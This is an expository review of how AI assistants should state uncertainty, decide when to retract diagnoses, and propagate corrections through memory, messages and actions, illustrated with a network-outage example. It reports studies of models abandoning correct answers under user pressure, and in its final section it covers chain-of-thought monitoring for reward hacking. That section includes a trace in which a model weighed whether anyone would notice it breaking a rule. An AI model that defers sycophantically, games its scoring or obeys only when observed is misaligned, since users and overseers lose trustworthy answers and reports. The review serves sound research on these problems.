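A general duty to be truthful about uncertainty doesn't determine which wording an assistant should use. "Probably", "70%" and "I haven't checked the network" can all truthfully qualify the same diagnosis. Writing down a norm also doesn't guarantee that models will follow it. Constantin notes that OpenAI acknowledges its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

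### Hedging everything

If an assistant puts "probably" in front of every claim, readers can't use the word to tell which claims to check. It mainly protects the assistant from ever being plainly wrong. This objection doesn't apply to hedges that vary with how reliable the claims are.

Suppose an assistant makes 100 claims, of which 80 are true. The engineer can check a claim in two minutes, and each false claim she acts on wastes ten. If every claim has the same hedge, she can either check them all, which takes 200 minutes, or check none and waste 200 minutes on the 20 false ones.

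Now suppose the assistant labels 60 of the claims "checked", of which 57 are true, and 40 "not checked", of which 23 are true. She checks only those 40, which takes 80 minutes, and loses another 30 minutes to the three false claims labeled "checked". The total is 110 minutes, an hour and a half less than without the labels, even though the claims are the same.

The saving depends on the labels being informative. If the assistant assigned them at random, about 80% of the claims in each group would be true, and she would be no better off than with a uniform hedge. She might even be worse off, because participants in Sun and colleagues' study followed such markers when the markers were unrelated to reliability.

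Most claims need no marker of uncertainty. If an assistant has counted hundreds of timed-out queries in the logs, it should say so plainly. It can then keep its markers for the diagnosis: "I think there's about a 70% chance that the problem is the database. I haven't checked the network yet. If it's dropping packets, I'll withdraw this." The user can read this in a few seconds and learn how likely the diagnosis is, what hasn't been checked and what would make the assistant withdraw it.

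The assistant also has to update its caveats as it works. Once it has tested the network, "I haven't checked the network yet" is false, even if the diagnosis is the same. If the test found no lost packets, the assistant should tell the engineer that the diagnosis is now more likely, because she may be delaying a restart until the check is done.

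## Deciding when to retract

An assistant may announce a diagnosis with 90% confidence and be only 65% confident in it an hour later. Whether it should then retract the diagnosis depends on how much harm leaving a false diagnosis in place would do, how much the engineer would lose if the assistant withdrew a correct one, and how disruptive the change would be.

### A threshold for retracting

Let *p* be the assistant's current confidence that its claim is true. *L* is the loss from leaving a false claim standing, such as a useless restart. *R* is the loss from withdrawing a true claim, which could lead the engineer to abandon the right lead. *S* is the loss from any change, including the time she needs to read it and rethink her plan.

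Leaving the claim in place has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*L*, and retracting it has an expected cost of *pR* + *S*. The assistant should therefore retract when

(1 − *p*)*L* > *pR* + *S*, or equivalently when *p* < (*L* − *S*) / (*L* + *R*).

Suppose *L* is 4, *R* is 1 and *S* is 0.5, in any unit. The threshold is 3.5/5, or 0.7. At 60% confidence, the expected loss is 1.6 from leaving the claim and 1.1 from retracting it, so the assistant should retract. At 80%, the expected loss is 0.8 from leaving it and 1.3 from retracting it, so the assistant should leave the claim in place.

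The threshold rises to 0.85 if the engineer is about to restart the database and *L* is 9, and falls to 0.25 if she is only curious and *L* is 1. *S* should not include the developer's wish to look consistent.

### Lowering the stated confidence instead

Under the rule with a threshold of 0.7, the assistant should retract a diagnosis it holds at 65% confidence, even though the diagnosis is still more likely true than false. The assistant can't honestly tell the engineer that the database is healthy, but it can say, "I was too sure about the database. I'd now put it at 65%."

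Suppose this warning reduces the loss caused by a false diagnosis from 4 to 0.75, because the engineer checks before acting, and adds a loss of 0.25 if the diagnosis is true. The warning is also a change, so *S* still applies. The assistant should then leave the claim unchanged above about 79% confidence, lower the stated confidence between 50% and 79%, and retract the claim below 50%.

Lowering the stated confidence works only if she takes the warning seriously. If she skims it, a false diagnosis still causes a loss of 2, so lowering the confidence never has the smallest expected loss and the 70% threshold applies again. An assistant that retracts at 65% should say that it was wrong to present the diagnosis as established and that the database may still be at fault.

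### Why announcing needs a higher bar

Before the assistant has named a cause, the engineer loses *R* if it withholds a true diagnosis and *L* if it announces a false one. *S* doesn't apply, because a first announcement doesn't change an earlier statement, but it does apply if the assistant later restores a diagnosis it has withdrawn. The same losses therefore give three different thresholds, for announcing, withdrawing and restoring a diagnosis.

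| Decision | Condition | Bar |
|---|---|---|
| Announce a claim | *p* > *L* / (*L* + *R*) | 0.8 |
| Retract it | *p* < (*L* − *S*) / (*L* + *R*) | 0.7 |
| Restore it after retracting | *p* > (*L* + *S*) / (*L* + *R*) | 0.9 |

With these bars, an assistant whose confidence moved between 78% and 82% would announce a diagnosis once and leave it in place, whereas with a single bar at 80% it would keep announcing and withdrawing the diagnosis.

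The bar for announcing should be somewhat higher than 0.8, because the formula leaves out the chance that the assistant will have to retract later. That chance depends on a basic property of rational belief.

### The martingale property

A rational reasoner's expected future confidence equals its present confidence, which is called the martingale property. If an assistant expected the next test to lower its confidence on average, it would already have a reason to lower it.

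Suppose that in each of 100 outages the assistant is 90% sure the database is at fault, and that it is right in 90 of them. It then runs a network test, which finds lost packets in 9 of the 10 outages where the network is at fault and in 6 of the 90 where the database is. The database is at fault in 6 of the 15 outages with lost packets, so the assistant's confidence should fall to 40% in those. In the other 85, the database is at fault in 84, so confidence should rise to almost 99%. The average confidence over all 100 outages is still 90%.

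The direction of the change is predictable here, since confidence will rise 85 times out of 100. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) turns the property into a test for language models. It informally describes the property as the rule that nobody should be able to predict the direction of an update, but its formal definition correctly concerns the average update. *Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023) explains the difference with the example of someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper. That person should be 99% sure that their confidence will rise, but the small chance of a very large fall balances the likely small gain.

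### How often a calibrated assistant should retract

The martingale property limits how often confidence can collapse. Suppose it starts at *p*, and let *r* be the probability that it ever falls to *q* or below. Stop following it at the moment it does. In those cases it is at most *q*, and in all the others it is at most 1. The average has to be *p*, so

*p* ≤ *rq* + (1 − *r*), which gives *r* ≤ (1 − *p*) / (1 − *q*).

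An assistant that announces claims when its confidence reaches 0.9 and retracts them if its confidence falls to 0.5 should retract at most 20% of the claims it announces (0.1/0.5).

| Confidence when announced | Confidence when retracted | Largest share retracted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 67% |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 33% |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 20% |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 2% |

The first row uses the bars for announcing and retracting calculated above. They are so close together that a perfectly calibrated assistant could end up retracting two-thirds of its diagnoses. This is a strong reason to wait for more evidence before announcing a diagnosis.

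The bound is a case of Ville's inequality, which *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) traces to Ville's 1939 work. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023) states it for any quantity that is never negative and whose expected value never rises. The chance that such a quantity ever reaches a level *m* is at most its expected starting value divided by *m*. The assistant's doubt, 1 − confidence, is such a quantity. It starts at 1 − *p* and has to reach 1 − *q*.

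An assistant comes closest to the bound when its confidence moves in small steps and it investigates until it is certain. Out of 100 claims announced at 0.9 confidence, 20 would then fall to 0.5, and half of those would be true. If the assistant retracted at 0.7 instead, it could retract 33 claims, about 23 of them true. A single decisive test leads to fewer retractions because confidence jumps past the threshold. In the network test example, confidence falls to 0.4 in only 15 out of 100 outages.

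Exceeding the bound, for example by retracting 40% of the claims announced at 0.9, suggests that the assistant's initial confidence was too high or that it overreacts to what it learns later. A small sample can also exceed the bound by chance. With 50 independent claims, the limit is 10 retractions on average, but 14 would not be surprising. Staying below the bound doesn't prove good judgement, since an assistant that never retracts anything also stays below it.

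The same reasoning applies to repeated swings in confidence. According to a comment on Carlsmith's essay, a rational reasoner should have less than a 0.5% chance of going from 20% to 30% confidence and back ten times. An assistant at 90% confidence should have at most a 1/5 chance of falling to 50%, then at most a 5/9 chance of climbing back to 90%, and then at most a 1/5 chance of falling to 50% again. So of the claims it announces at 90%, it should retract, restore and again retract no more than one in 45.

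*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) gives a test of rational updating that needs no thresholds. It measures movement as the sum of the squared changes in confidence. For a rational reasoner who starts with confidence *p* and eventually learns the truth, the expected total is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.09 for a claim that starts at 90%. A single fall from 90% to 50% contributes 0.16, so most investigations must involve much less movement than that. When Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to several thousand people forecasting political events, beliefs moved about 20% more than they should have.

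### Four reasons to change an answer

The assistant's confidence can fall for several reasons, and they don't all justify the same response.

The simplest reason to retract a conclusion is new evidence. Suppose an assistant gives an engineer a diagnosis, and the logs later show lost packets that contradict it. The diagnosis may have been reasonable when the assistant made it, and the retraction should mention the lost packets so that the engineer can judge the evidence herself.

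An assistant that finds an error in its own work has reason to withdraw the argument that relied on it, but not always the conclusion. Suppose it blamed the database because it misread a timestamp. Its confidence should now match the remaining evidence, and could still be 75% if hundreds of queries timed out.

More computation can also change an answer without new facts, for example when the assistant works through a calculation it had only estimated. The bound on retractions still applies if the assistant's confidence is calibrated both before and after the extra work.

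A user's doubt alone is the hardest case, because it can be evidence. Suppose an assistant makes 200 diagnoses with 90% confidence, and 180 are right. Engineers ask "Are you sure?" about 10 of the wrong ones and 45 of the right ones, so 45 of the 55 diagnoses they question are right. The assistant should therefore lower its confidence from 90% to about 82% when questioned, which isn't low enough to retract at a threshold of 70%.

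An expert who questioned 18 of the 20 wrong diagnoses and only 9 of the 180 right ones would deserve much more weight. Her doubt alone should lower the assistant's confidence to 33%. Someone who asks "Are you sure?" after every answer provides no evidence. The assistant often can't tell which kind of user it has, so it should normally treat doubt as a reason to check again and base its decision on the result.

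### Models under pressure

*Certainty robustness* (Saadat and Nemzer, 2026) tested how four models from 2025 respond to doubt. Each model answered 200 mathematics and reasoning questions. The researchers then replied to every answer with "Are you sure?" and, in a separate copy of the conversation, with "You are wrong!" Neither reply contained evidence about the question. The table shows how many wrong answers each model corrected and how many correct answers it replaced with wrong ones.

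| Model | Correct at first | "Are you sure?": corrections / unjustified flips | "You are wrong!": corrections / unjustified flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 7 / 2 | 11 / 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 10 / 9 | 11 / 93 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 6 / 72 | 11 / 30 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 12 / 6 | 18 / 14 |

GPT-5.2 abandoned more than half of its correct answers after "Are you sure?" but fewer than a quarter after "You are wrong!" Claude Sonnet 4.5 was fairly steady after "Are you sure?" but abandoned 71% of its correct answers after "You are wrong!" A developer who tested only one of these replies could draw the wrong conclusion about which model is more reliable.

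With the values used above, Claude's 10 corrections and 9 unjustified flips leave users slightly worse off. Each correction reduces users' losses by *L* − *S*, or 3.5, for a total of 35. Each unjustified flip replaces a true answer with a false one and increases losses by *L* + *S*, or 4.5, for a total of 40.5. If Claude had withdrawn those nine correct answers without replacing them, each withdrawal would have increased losses by only *R* + *S*, or 1.5. An assistant that loses confidence under pressure should therefore say so, and adopt another answer only when it has a reason to.

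Saadat and Nemzer also asked the models for their confidence from 1 to 100. They added the number to a model's score if its answer was right and subtracted it if wrong. Gemini's high score of 13,795 can't show that it was well calibrated, although they take it as a sign of this. With 169 right answers and 31 wrong ones, Gemini would have scored 13,800 by claiming 100% confidence every time.

### Arguments for the wrong answer

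A user may also give reasons, which may be bad. Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Who Flips?* with 2,052 multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They told models to write arguments for wrong options. In a new conversation, when a model had answered a question correctly, they showed it one of these arguments and asked again. They described the argument only as reasoning that supported another choice, without having a user claim to disagree.

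The seven models abandoned between 17.5% (Qwen3.5-35B) and 97.3% (Llama 3.1 8B) of their correct answers, with GPT-5.1 at 23.4%. On average, ten-sentence arguments worked about as well as one-sentence arguments. Models gave up 21% of their correct answers in elementary mathematics but 81% in moral disputes.

Telling a model that it had written the argument itself in an earlier session raised the rate for every model, by 7.1 percentage points on average and by 18.7 for Qwen3.5-4B. An assistant that keeps notes between sessions may therefore give extra weight to an old, mistaken line of reasoning when it rereads it as its own.

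The experiment included only arguments for wrong answers, so a model that ignored every argument would have scored perfectly. The researchers also turned off the models' reasoning, which may have prevented some models from finding the flaws.

### What a flip rate hides

A model's flip rate is the share of its answers that it changes under pressure. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) examines what the flip rate leaves out, using about 760,000 replayed conversations with eleven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Sycophancy here means deferring to users more than the evidence justifies. Each replay contained a question, an answer, one line from the user and a request to answer again. Matching replays without the user's line showed how often the model would have changed its answer anyway.

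Most of the questions asked whether an action in a short story was morally wrong. On these, which models looked weak depended on the type of pressure. Some lines stated the opposite opinion, while others disputed the answer without offering an alternative. A fairly confident opposing opinion moved GPT-5 mini by 38 percentage points, but a mild challenge moved it by only 5. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved by 13 and 22 points, respectively. Across ten of the models, the rankings under the two kinds of pressure were almost unrelated.

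Before showing a model any opinions, Huang and Zhang had it answer every question 21 times to find out where it was undecided. The effect of an opinion was about 40 points larger on questions where the model's answers were split than on those where all 21 agreed. This is partly rational, since weak evidence should change a 55% belief more easily than a 99% belief. But for the three models that opinions moved most, about half of the total effect came from questions that the model had answered the same way all 21 times.

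A flip rate also doesn't distinguish correcting a mistake from giving in to pressure. To separate the two, the researchers gave six models arithmetic problems with known answers. Under several kinds of pressure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 redid its calculation in writing in 70% to 91% of its replies, up from 15% without pressure, and 85% to 94% of the recalculated answers were right. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without showing any new work, and when the pressure was a stated opinion, it abandoned right answers more readily than wrong ones. Recalculating, as Sonnet did, is a good reason to change an answer, but Haiku was mostly giving in.

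Showing the work doesn't always help. When challenged, Sonnet was less likely to drop its wrong answer if it had been given a flawed derivation than if it had been given only the answer. It still corrected the flawed derivation far more often than it abandoned a sound one.

### Stubbornness and giving way

The same model can be both too reluctant to change its answer and too easily swayed by disagreement. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) found that showing Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview their first answer made them more confident in it and less likely to change it. The models also gave far more weight to advice that contradicted them than to advice that agreed with them, which a rational reasoner would not have done.

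Training or instructing a model to stand firm can make it ignore people who are right.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, compared how models respond to a user's claim and to the same claim from a credible source, such as a textbook. In half of the cases, the claim was correct and the model's first answer was wrong. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer much less often than Claude Sonnet 5 did (21% against 78%), but it also followed the credible source much less often (27% against 98%). Adding instructions not to defer to the user also made models less likely to follow the source, although the instructions didn't mention the source.

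Shapira and colleagues argue that models defer to users mainly because they treat a user's claim as evidence and rely on it too heavily, rather than to gain approval. Models followed the user about as often when told that only an independent grader would see the answer. In models with public weights, removing a small set of weights that supported deference to users also made the models respond less to reliable corrections.

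Training a model to resist unsupported objections can also make it worse at correcting its mistakes. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained four small models to keep correct answers when a user objected without evidence. On a set of fact-checking questions, this training reduced how often Llama 3.1 8B abandoned correct answers without evidence by 33 percentage points. But the share of wrong answers it corrected after reading a relevant passage also fell by about 50 points. Training both skills together worked better, and Llama 3.1 8B improved at both by more than 10 points on two of the four sets of questions. However, every model had at least one set on which the two skills did not improve together.

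Hussain and Nielbo (2026) offer a convincing explanation in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*. A model that has only its own answer and other models' answers can lean towards either, but it can't tell when it should. They told 23 models that several other models unanimously disagreed with their answer, sometimes rightly and sometimes wrongly. An instruction to reflect before answering made models keep 7.9 percentage points more of their correct answers on a broad test of knowledge, but accept 15.3 points fewer valid corrections. Even an instruction to judge the answers on their merits led to a similar trade-off.

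The exception was step-by-step reasoning in subjects such as mathematics and physics, where models could often work out the answer themselves. With it, they kept 7.2 points more of their correct answers and accepted 9.6 points more valid corrections. In subjects that depend on recall, reasoning had no clear effect on either. Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects into these two groups after seeing a similar pattern in their other tests, so the result needs a new test. They expect search or tools to help in the same way but haven't tested this.

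The outage assistant's independent check is the network test. If the engineer says "I'm sure it's not the database", the assistant should ask what she has seen and run the test before it changes its diagnosis.

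## Withdrawing a claim and what was built on it

By the time the assistant retracts its diagnosis that the database is at fault, it may have told the engineer that a restart will help, saved the diagnosis in its memory and sent a message to the support desk. Deleting the diagnosis from its answer changes none of this, so the assistant also has to find everything that depended on the diagnosis and work out which parts are still correct.

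### Truth maintenance

In 1979 the computer scientist Jon Doyle introduced truth maintenance systems, which store the reasons for each belief so that a program can trace which other beliefs depend on it. Doyle's *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (1992) describes a justification as a triple (*I*, *O*, *c*). The system must believe the conclusion *c* if it believes everything in the list *I* and nothing in *O*.

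The list *O* makes provisional beliefs possible. For example, the diagnosis could have this justification:

({hundreds of queries timed out}, {packets are going missing}, the database is at fault).

The assistant then believes the diagnosis as long as it knows about the timeouts and hasn't found missing packets. The list *O* works like the withdrawal condition in a well-worded claim, except that the program applies it automatically.

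Suppose the assistant has drawn three conclusions from the diagnosis before it finds the lost packets.

| Conclusion | Justifications | After the assistant finds lost packets |
|---|---|---|
| A restart will bring the shop back | The database is at fault | Withdrawn |
| The database team should handle the outage | The database is at fault | Withdrawn |
| Some orders were not saved | The database is at fault; separately, the payment log shows 40 payments without an order | Kept, because of the payment log |

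A belief goes only when it loses its last independent justification, so the missing orders remain a problem whatever caused the outage.

A withdrawn conclusion may still be true. A restart might help for some other reason, but the assistant no longer has grounds to expect it. The system also keeps the old justifications, so if the report of lost packets turns out to come from a faulty monitor, removing that report restores the diagnosis and the two conclusions withdrawn with it.

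Doyle's system doesn't let beliefs support each other in a circle. Suppose the assistant concludes from this outage that the database is unreliable, and later blames the database for the outage because it is unreliable. Without this rule, the two beliefs would still support each other after the original evidence was withdrawn.

### Belief contraction

Justifications show which conclusions depend on a withdrawn claim, but they don't always determine which claim to withdraw. Suppose the assistant believes that the database is healthy and that the network switch is healthy, and then learns that at least one of them is faulty. It can restore consistency by giving up either belief.

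Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985), in *On the logic of theory change*, developed a general theory of such changes, now called AGM after their initials. Contraction means removing a statement *p* from a set of beliefs *K* so that the remaining beliefs no longer imply it. The loss should be as small as possible. To achieve this, the theory considers *K* ⊥ *p*, the collection of all the largest subsets of *K* that do not imply *p*. A selection function γ picks the best of these subsets, and the result is whatever they have in common:

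*K* ÷ *p* = ⋂ γ(*K* ⊥ *p*).

In the example, *p* is "the database and the switch are both healthy". If *K* contains only the two separate beliefs, the largest subsets are {the database is healthy} and {the switch is healthy}. If γ picks one subset, the assistant keeps that belief. If γ picks both, the assistant keeps neither, because the subsets share no beliefs.

AGM leaves the choice of γ open. Gärdenfors later proposed ranking beliefs by how useful they are in inquiry and giving up the lowest-ranked ones, but someone still has to supply the ranking. The assistant could drop whichever belief it has checked least. That may be sensible, but it is a judgement about the outage and doesn't follow from the logic.

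The standard theory also treats a person's beliefs as including everything that follows from them, which causes problems when the person gives up a belief and later readopts it. Its "recovery" rule requires that removing a belief and adding it back restores all the original beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) gives a counterexample. Someone reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, learns that the book is a novel, and stops believing that she had a child. The reader then learns from a reliable source that she did have a child. Under the recovery rule, the reader must again believe that she had both a son and a daughter, although the only evidence for that was the novel.

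One solution is to store only the beliefs a person holds independently and to discard anything derived from them once its support has gone. In the encyclopedia's example, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs separately, while Bob infers her vote from his belief that she will vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it. When they learn that the party won't support it, Abe still expects her vote and Bob doesn't. A list of an assistant's conclusions is therefore not enough to revise them correctly.

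Gärdenfors objected that recording reasons is not worth the effort, because people seldom have to withdraw a justification. Doyle replied that keeping a ranking of beliefs up to date may take at least as much effort. The objection is also weaker for provisional claims, because an assistant makes them knowing that it may have to withdraw them.

### Conclusions saved in memory

*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) tested what happens when an assistant remembers conclusions without their reasons. In long simulated histories, an assistant verified software and other items, then published the ones that passed. An item failed if anything it depended on failed. In one history, a library passed verification because a model it used had passed, and the model had passed because its signing key was valid. Many sessions later, the user mentioned that the key had been revoked.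 The saved record "library passed" had been true when the assistant wrote it, but it did not mention the key.

When its memory stored facts separately, the assistant published 62% of the items that should have failed because of something they depended on. The researchers' alternative, Tether, records what each result depends on. Before the assistant reads a result, a program searches the whole memory for failures in anything the result depends on and marks the result as unsettled if it finds one. Tether reduced the share of these items published to 0.3%, with 37% fewer checks than verifying everything again. Discarding every earlier result after any failure was just as safe but took 32% more checks than Tether.

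Tether depends on complete records. When users stated a dependency in a different session from the result it supported, the assistant published between 9.4% and 22.1% of such items. Wang and colleagues advise an assistant with incomplete records to verify everything if a single mistake would be unacceptable.

Tracing the consequences of a withdrawn claim is easy once the assistant knows which statements depend on which, but identifying those dependencies takes judgement. *Grounded Continuation* (2026) describes a checker that found every affected statement, including indirect ones, when it had the correct dependencies, and each search took less than a microsecond. *TRACE* (2026) gives the example of a travel plan, where a later conversation about trains doesn't invalidate an itinerary, but a confirmed change of destination can invalidate a recommendation for the old destination. *A State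 Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) notes that wrong dependency judgements cause both missed and unnecessary revisions.

The assistant should mark a record as withdrawn instead of deleting it. As *PACMI* (2026) points out, an outdated record is still the right answer to a question about the past. If the engineer asks why she restarted the database at two o'clock, the assistant needs the old diagnosis to answer. An earlier paragraph on the screen can also stay, with a visible note that the assistant has withdrawn it.

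### Files, messages and actions

*Revisable by Design* (2026) explains that an assistant can always restore its working context to an earlier point by deleting everything after it, but can undo only some of its effects on the world. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts actions into five classes and suggests how much freedom an assistant should have with each. The examples below apply these classes to the outage.

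| Class | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Reading the logs | Act |
| Restorable | Editing a private settings file after saving a copy | Act, then tell the user |
| Compensable | Renting a spare server that can be cancelled for a small fee | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| Hard to recover | Restarting the database | Ask each time |
| Irreversible | Emailing customers about the cause | Never act alone |

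The boundaries between the project's draft classes are uncertain. When Sufi rated 148 tools with AI assistance, only 75 ratings matched the draft classes, and 67 of the other 73 were more severe.

Even a restorable change can be hard to undo safely. In one experiment, an agent edited a file and a colleague then edited a different paragraph. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit erased the colleague's work in all four test files, while a merge that removed only the agent's edit preserved the colleague's work in all four. When both had edited the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. The outage assistant should therefore check whether anyone has changed a file since its own edit before restoring it.

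Researchers disagree about whether a sent message can be reversed. *Task-State Governance* (2026) counts a mistaken notification as something an assistant can compensate for by sending a cancellation. Waghmare and Sufi count any deliberate message to outsiders as irreversible, even if the assistant can delete it, because people may already have read it. The stricter view is safer for a diagnosis because retracted explanations continue to influence readers. The assistant still needs to send a follow-up message, but it shouldn't rely on that message to undo the damage.

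The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works, and even fewer had a way to undo effects outside the system.

The assistant should therefore be more willing to wait for evidence when an action is harder to undo. Suppose it is 80% sure of the database diagnosis, and a three-minute network test would settle the question. Switching the shop to a backup database would take two minutes to reverse, so the expected loss from switching immediately is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 minutes. That is less than the three minutes the test would take, so the assistant should switch without waiting. Deleting a queue of unprocessed orders that seems to be blocking the database would be permanent. If losing those orders is as bad as two more hours offline, the expected loss is 0.2 × 120 = 24 minutes, and the assistant should wait for the test.

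Irreversible steps should wait until the assistant commits to a diagnosis, because its remaining work could still change the diagnosis. The engineer should also approve each of these steps, since the assistant could commit to a diagnosis that is wrong.

### Errors in reused text

A withdrawn claim can also survive in text that other people or programs have copied. In *When Generated Information Returns*, Liu (2026) studied this with small simulated communities of language models. In each round, two writers wrote short articles from a packet of source texts in which a false version of a fact outnumbered the true version by three to one. From the third round, the writers in one branch also received the previous round's articles, while those in the other received additional outside texts.

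After five rounds, the complete false claim appeared in 92 of 96 articles in the branch that reused articles and in 85 of 96 in the other, a difference of 7.3 percentage points (95% interval 2.1 to 13.5). Six of the seven additional articles came from one model, Kimi-K2.6, so the effect may not be general. Many articles reported the false claim as something others believed. Fewer articles endorsed it in the branch that reused articles (14 compared with 22), but that difference could be due to chance.

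Liu also tried removing the false detail from earlier articles. In one case, a NASA briefing was in Washington, and the edit changed "place the event in Houston" to "place it in one location". The next writer named Houston anyway, because other texts in the packet still did. Overall, the false claim appeared without being rejected in 35 of 48 new articles with the detail left in and 36 of 48 with it removed. A second set of articles gave 36 in both cases.

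This is a harsh test because the false texts keep coming. In a company, the assistant may be able to correct the original source, but that will do little if the diagnosis is also in the incident ticket, the chat and a weekly summary. The next writer can also pick up the diagnosis from a sentence such as "some reports blamed the database", even though that sentence doesn't endorse it.

In *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought*, Conklin and North (2026) propose a way for users to trace such reuse within a conversation. Each exchange becomes a "Knowledge Card" that holds the question, the answer, any available reasoning and their sources. An "Assumption Ledger" lists the claims that later exchanges reuse, so a user can dispute one and see which later answers may need review. Conklin and North suggest deciding what to inspect first by multiplying a step's uncertainty by the importance of the conclusions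 that depend on it.

They warn that removing a passage leaves any restatements of it in later answers or summaries, and that the links the system infers may be wrong. Their prototype lets users view and navigate the workspace, but they have only proposed edits that change the model's later answers. They have not yet reported whether it helps users correct anything.

### What a correction should contain

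A good correction names the withdrawn claim, explains why it failed, gives the replacement and lists what else changes. In the outage, the assistant could write:

"I was wrong to say the database was at fault. It answers promptly on its own machine, but packets from the shop's servers aren't reaching it, so the problem is probably in the network. Could you leave the database running and ask the network team to take over from the database team? The payment log independently shows that some orders are missing, so that conclusion still stands. I've corrected the incident ticket and sent the support desk a follow-up."

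The evidence is strongest for naming the claim being withdrawn. In *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* (Wong, Yu and colleagues, 2026), 74 students read pairs of short news reports, such as two about a fire supposedly lit on purpose. The second report either left this cause uncorrected, attributed the fire to lightning without mentioning the earlier claim, or first recalled the claim and said the authorities had ruled it out. The researchers scored, from 0 to 1, how much the students' later judgements relied on the original cause.

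| Second report | Reliance on the original cause | Recalled that the cause had changed |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.70 | – |
| New cause only | 0.55 | 32% |
| Old claim named and ruled out, then new cause | 0.49 | 53% |

Giving only the new cause resembles silent revision, so the result favours retracting a claim openly over just replacing it. However, the further fall in reliance was small, and the study can't separate the effect of repeating the old claim from that of explicitly ruling it out. Wong and colleagues found little support in earlier research for the worry that repeating a false claim in a correction makes people believe it more.

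Explaining how the error arose may not make the correction more persuasive. Connor Desai and Reimers (2022), in *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, tested this on 365 people with the warehouse fire story. Some read only that the claim about paint and gas was false, some also read that it came from a mistake, and others that it came from a lie. All three corrections reduced reliance on the claim, but the study found no evidence that either explanation helped further. A second experiment, which added a story about a van crash, gave the same result.

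The assistant should still briefly give its reason, because the engineer can use it to check the retraction and find related errors. For example, if the assistant misread a timestamp, the engineer should also doubt its other conclusions about when things happened. Connor Desai and Reimers tested a different benefit.

The main argument for giving a replacement cause is the theory that people keep using a retracted cause because removing it leaves a gap in their account of events. Wong and colleagues' experiment doesn't test this theory, since both of their corrections supplied a new cause. If the assistant has no replacement, it should say "I don't yet know the cause" instead of filling the gap with another guess.

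None of these experiments with people tested whether it helps to list what else changes when a claim is withdrawn. The best evidence is that the assistants in Wang and colleagues' study often failed to work out the consequences themselves. When an assistant decided on a failing item from an outdated result without checking, it published the item in 199 of 318 cases, even when a record about the underlying failure was in the text it had just read. People may do better, but the engineer shouldn't have to work out under pressure that "the database is healthy" also means "cancel the restart". The same correction has to reach everyone who received the diagnosis, including the support desk, whose staff may still be repeating it to customers.

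## How overseers misread provisional reasoning

The engineer sees only what the outage assistant tells her. An overseer may also see ideas that the assistant considered and dropped, and can mistake one of them for a plan or a conclusion.

### What overseers read

The overseer is often another language model, which reads every reasoning trace and passes the suspicious ones to a person. It may also see the assistant's interim reports, final answer and action log.

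Developers value the trace because it can reveal misconduct that is hard to see in the other records. In *CoT Monitoring* ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, another name for the reasoning trace), OpenAI researchers had GPT-4o check a more capable model's traces on programming tasks for reward hacking. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Reading the trace could be far more effective than watching only the model's actions and outputs.

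Some overseers read not the original reasoning but a translation or summary, which can lose the few words that mark an idea as abandoned. As Davies and Bearman (2026) point out in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, OpenAI printed "plain-language interpretations" beside excerpts of its agents' reasoning in an incident report, presumably because the originals were hard to follow.

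### Four misreadings

| Misreading | What the assistant writes | What the overseer wrongly concludes |
|---|---|---|
| A rejected option looks like an intention | "I could restart the database without asking, but she has to approve that." | The assistant planned an unauthorised restart. |
| An interim answer looks like the verdict | "So it's the database. Let me check the network too." | The assistant's diagnosis was the database. |
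| A written error seems to have shaped the answer | "The timeouts began at 2:15." (The log shows 2:50.) | The network diagnosis is unsound, although it depends only on the lost packets. |
| A tidy answer seems to prove that nothing changed | "The network is dropping packets." | The assistant never blamed the database, so there is no old ticket to correct. |

OpenAI has published a trace in which a model was told not to write code but considered doing so anyway. The model considered whether anyone would know, noted that the code would be visible, and concluded, "Better abide by 'don't write code'". An overseer who stopped reading halfway would report a violation that never happened. The full trace still gives some cause for concern, because the model gave the risk of being seen as a reason to obey. So a rejected option can be useful evidence about a model's reasons even when the model did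 nothing wrong.

An overseer who treats an interim answer as final will often be right by luck, since reasoning models mostly confirm their first answer to mathematics problems. Reading the whole trace prevents the mistake in the remaining cases, but an overseer who has to stop a harmful action before it happens can't always wait for the end. If the assistant writes "I'll restart the database now", the overseer should hold the restart until someone approves it, but shouldn't record a database fault as the assistant's final diagnosis.

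### Written errors that don't affect the answer

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tested how often a mistake in the written reasoning leads to a wrong answer. They took problems that Google's Gemma 2 9B had solved correctly in at least three steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. Some alterations changed a number or an operation. Others added a false statement, such as a confident claim that a wrong option was correct.

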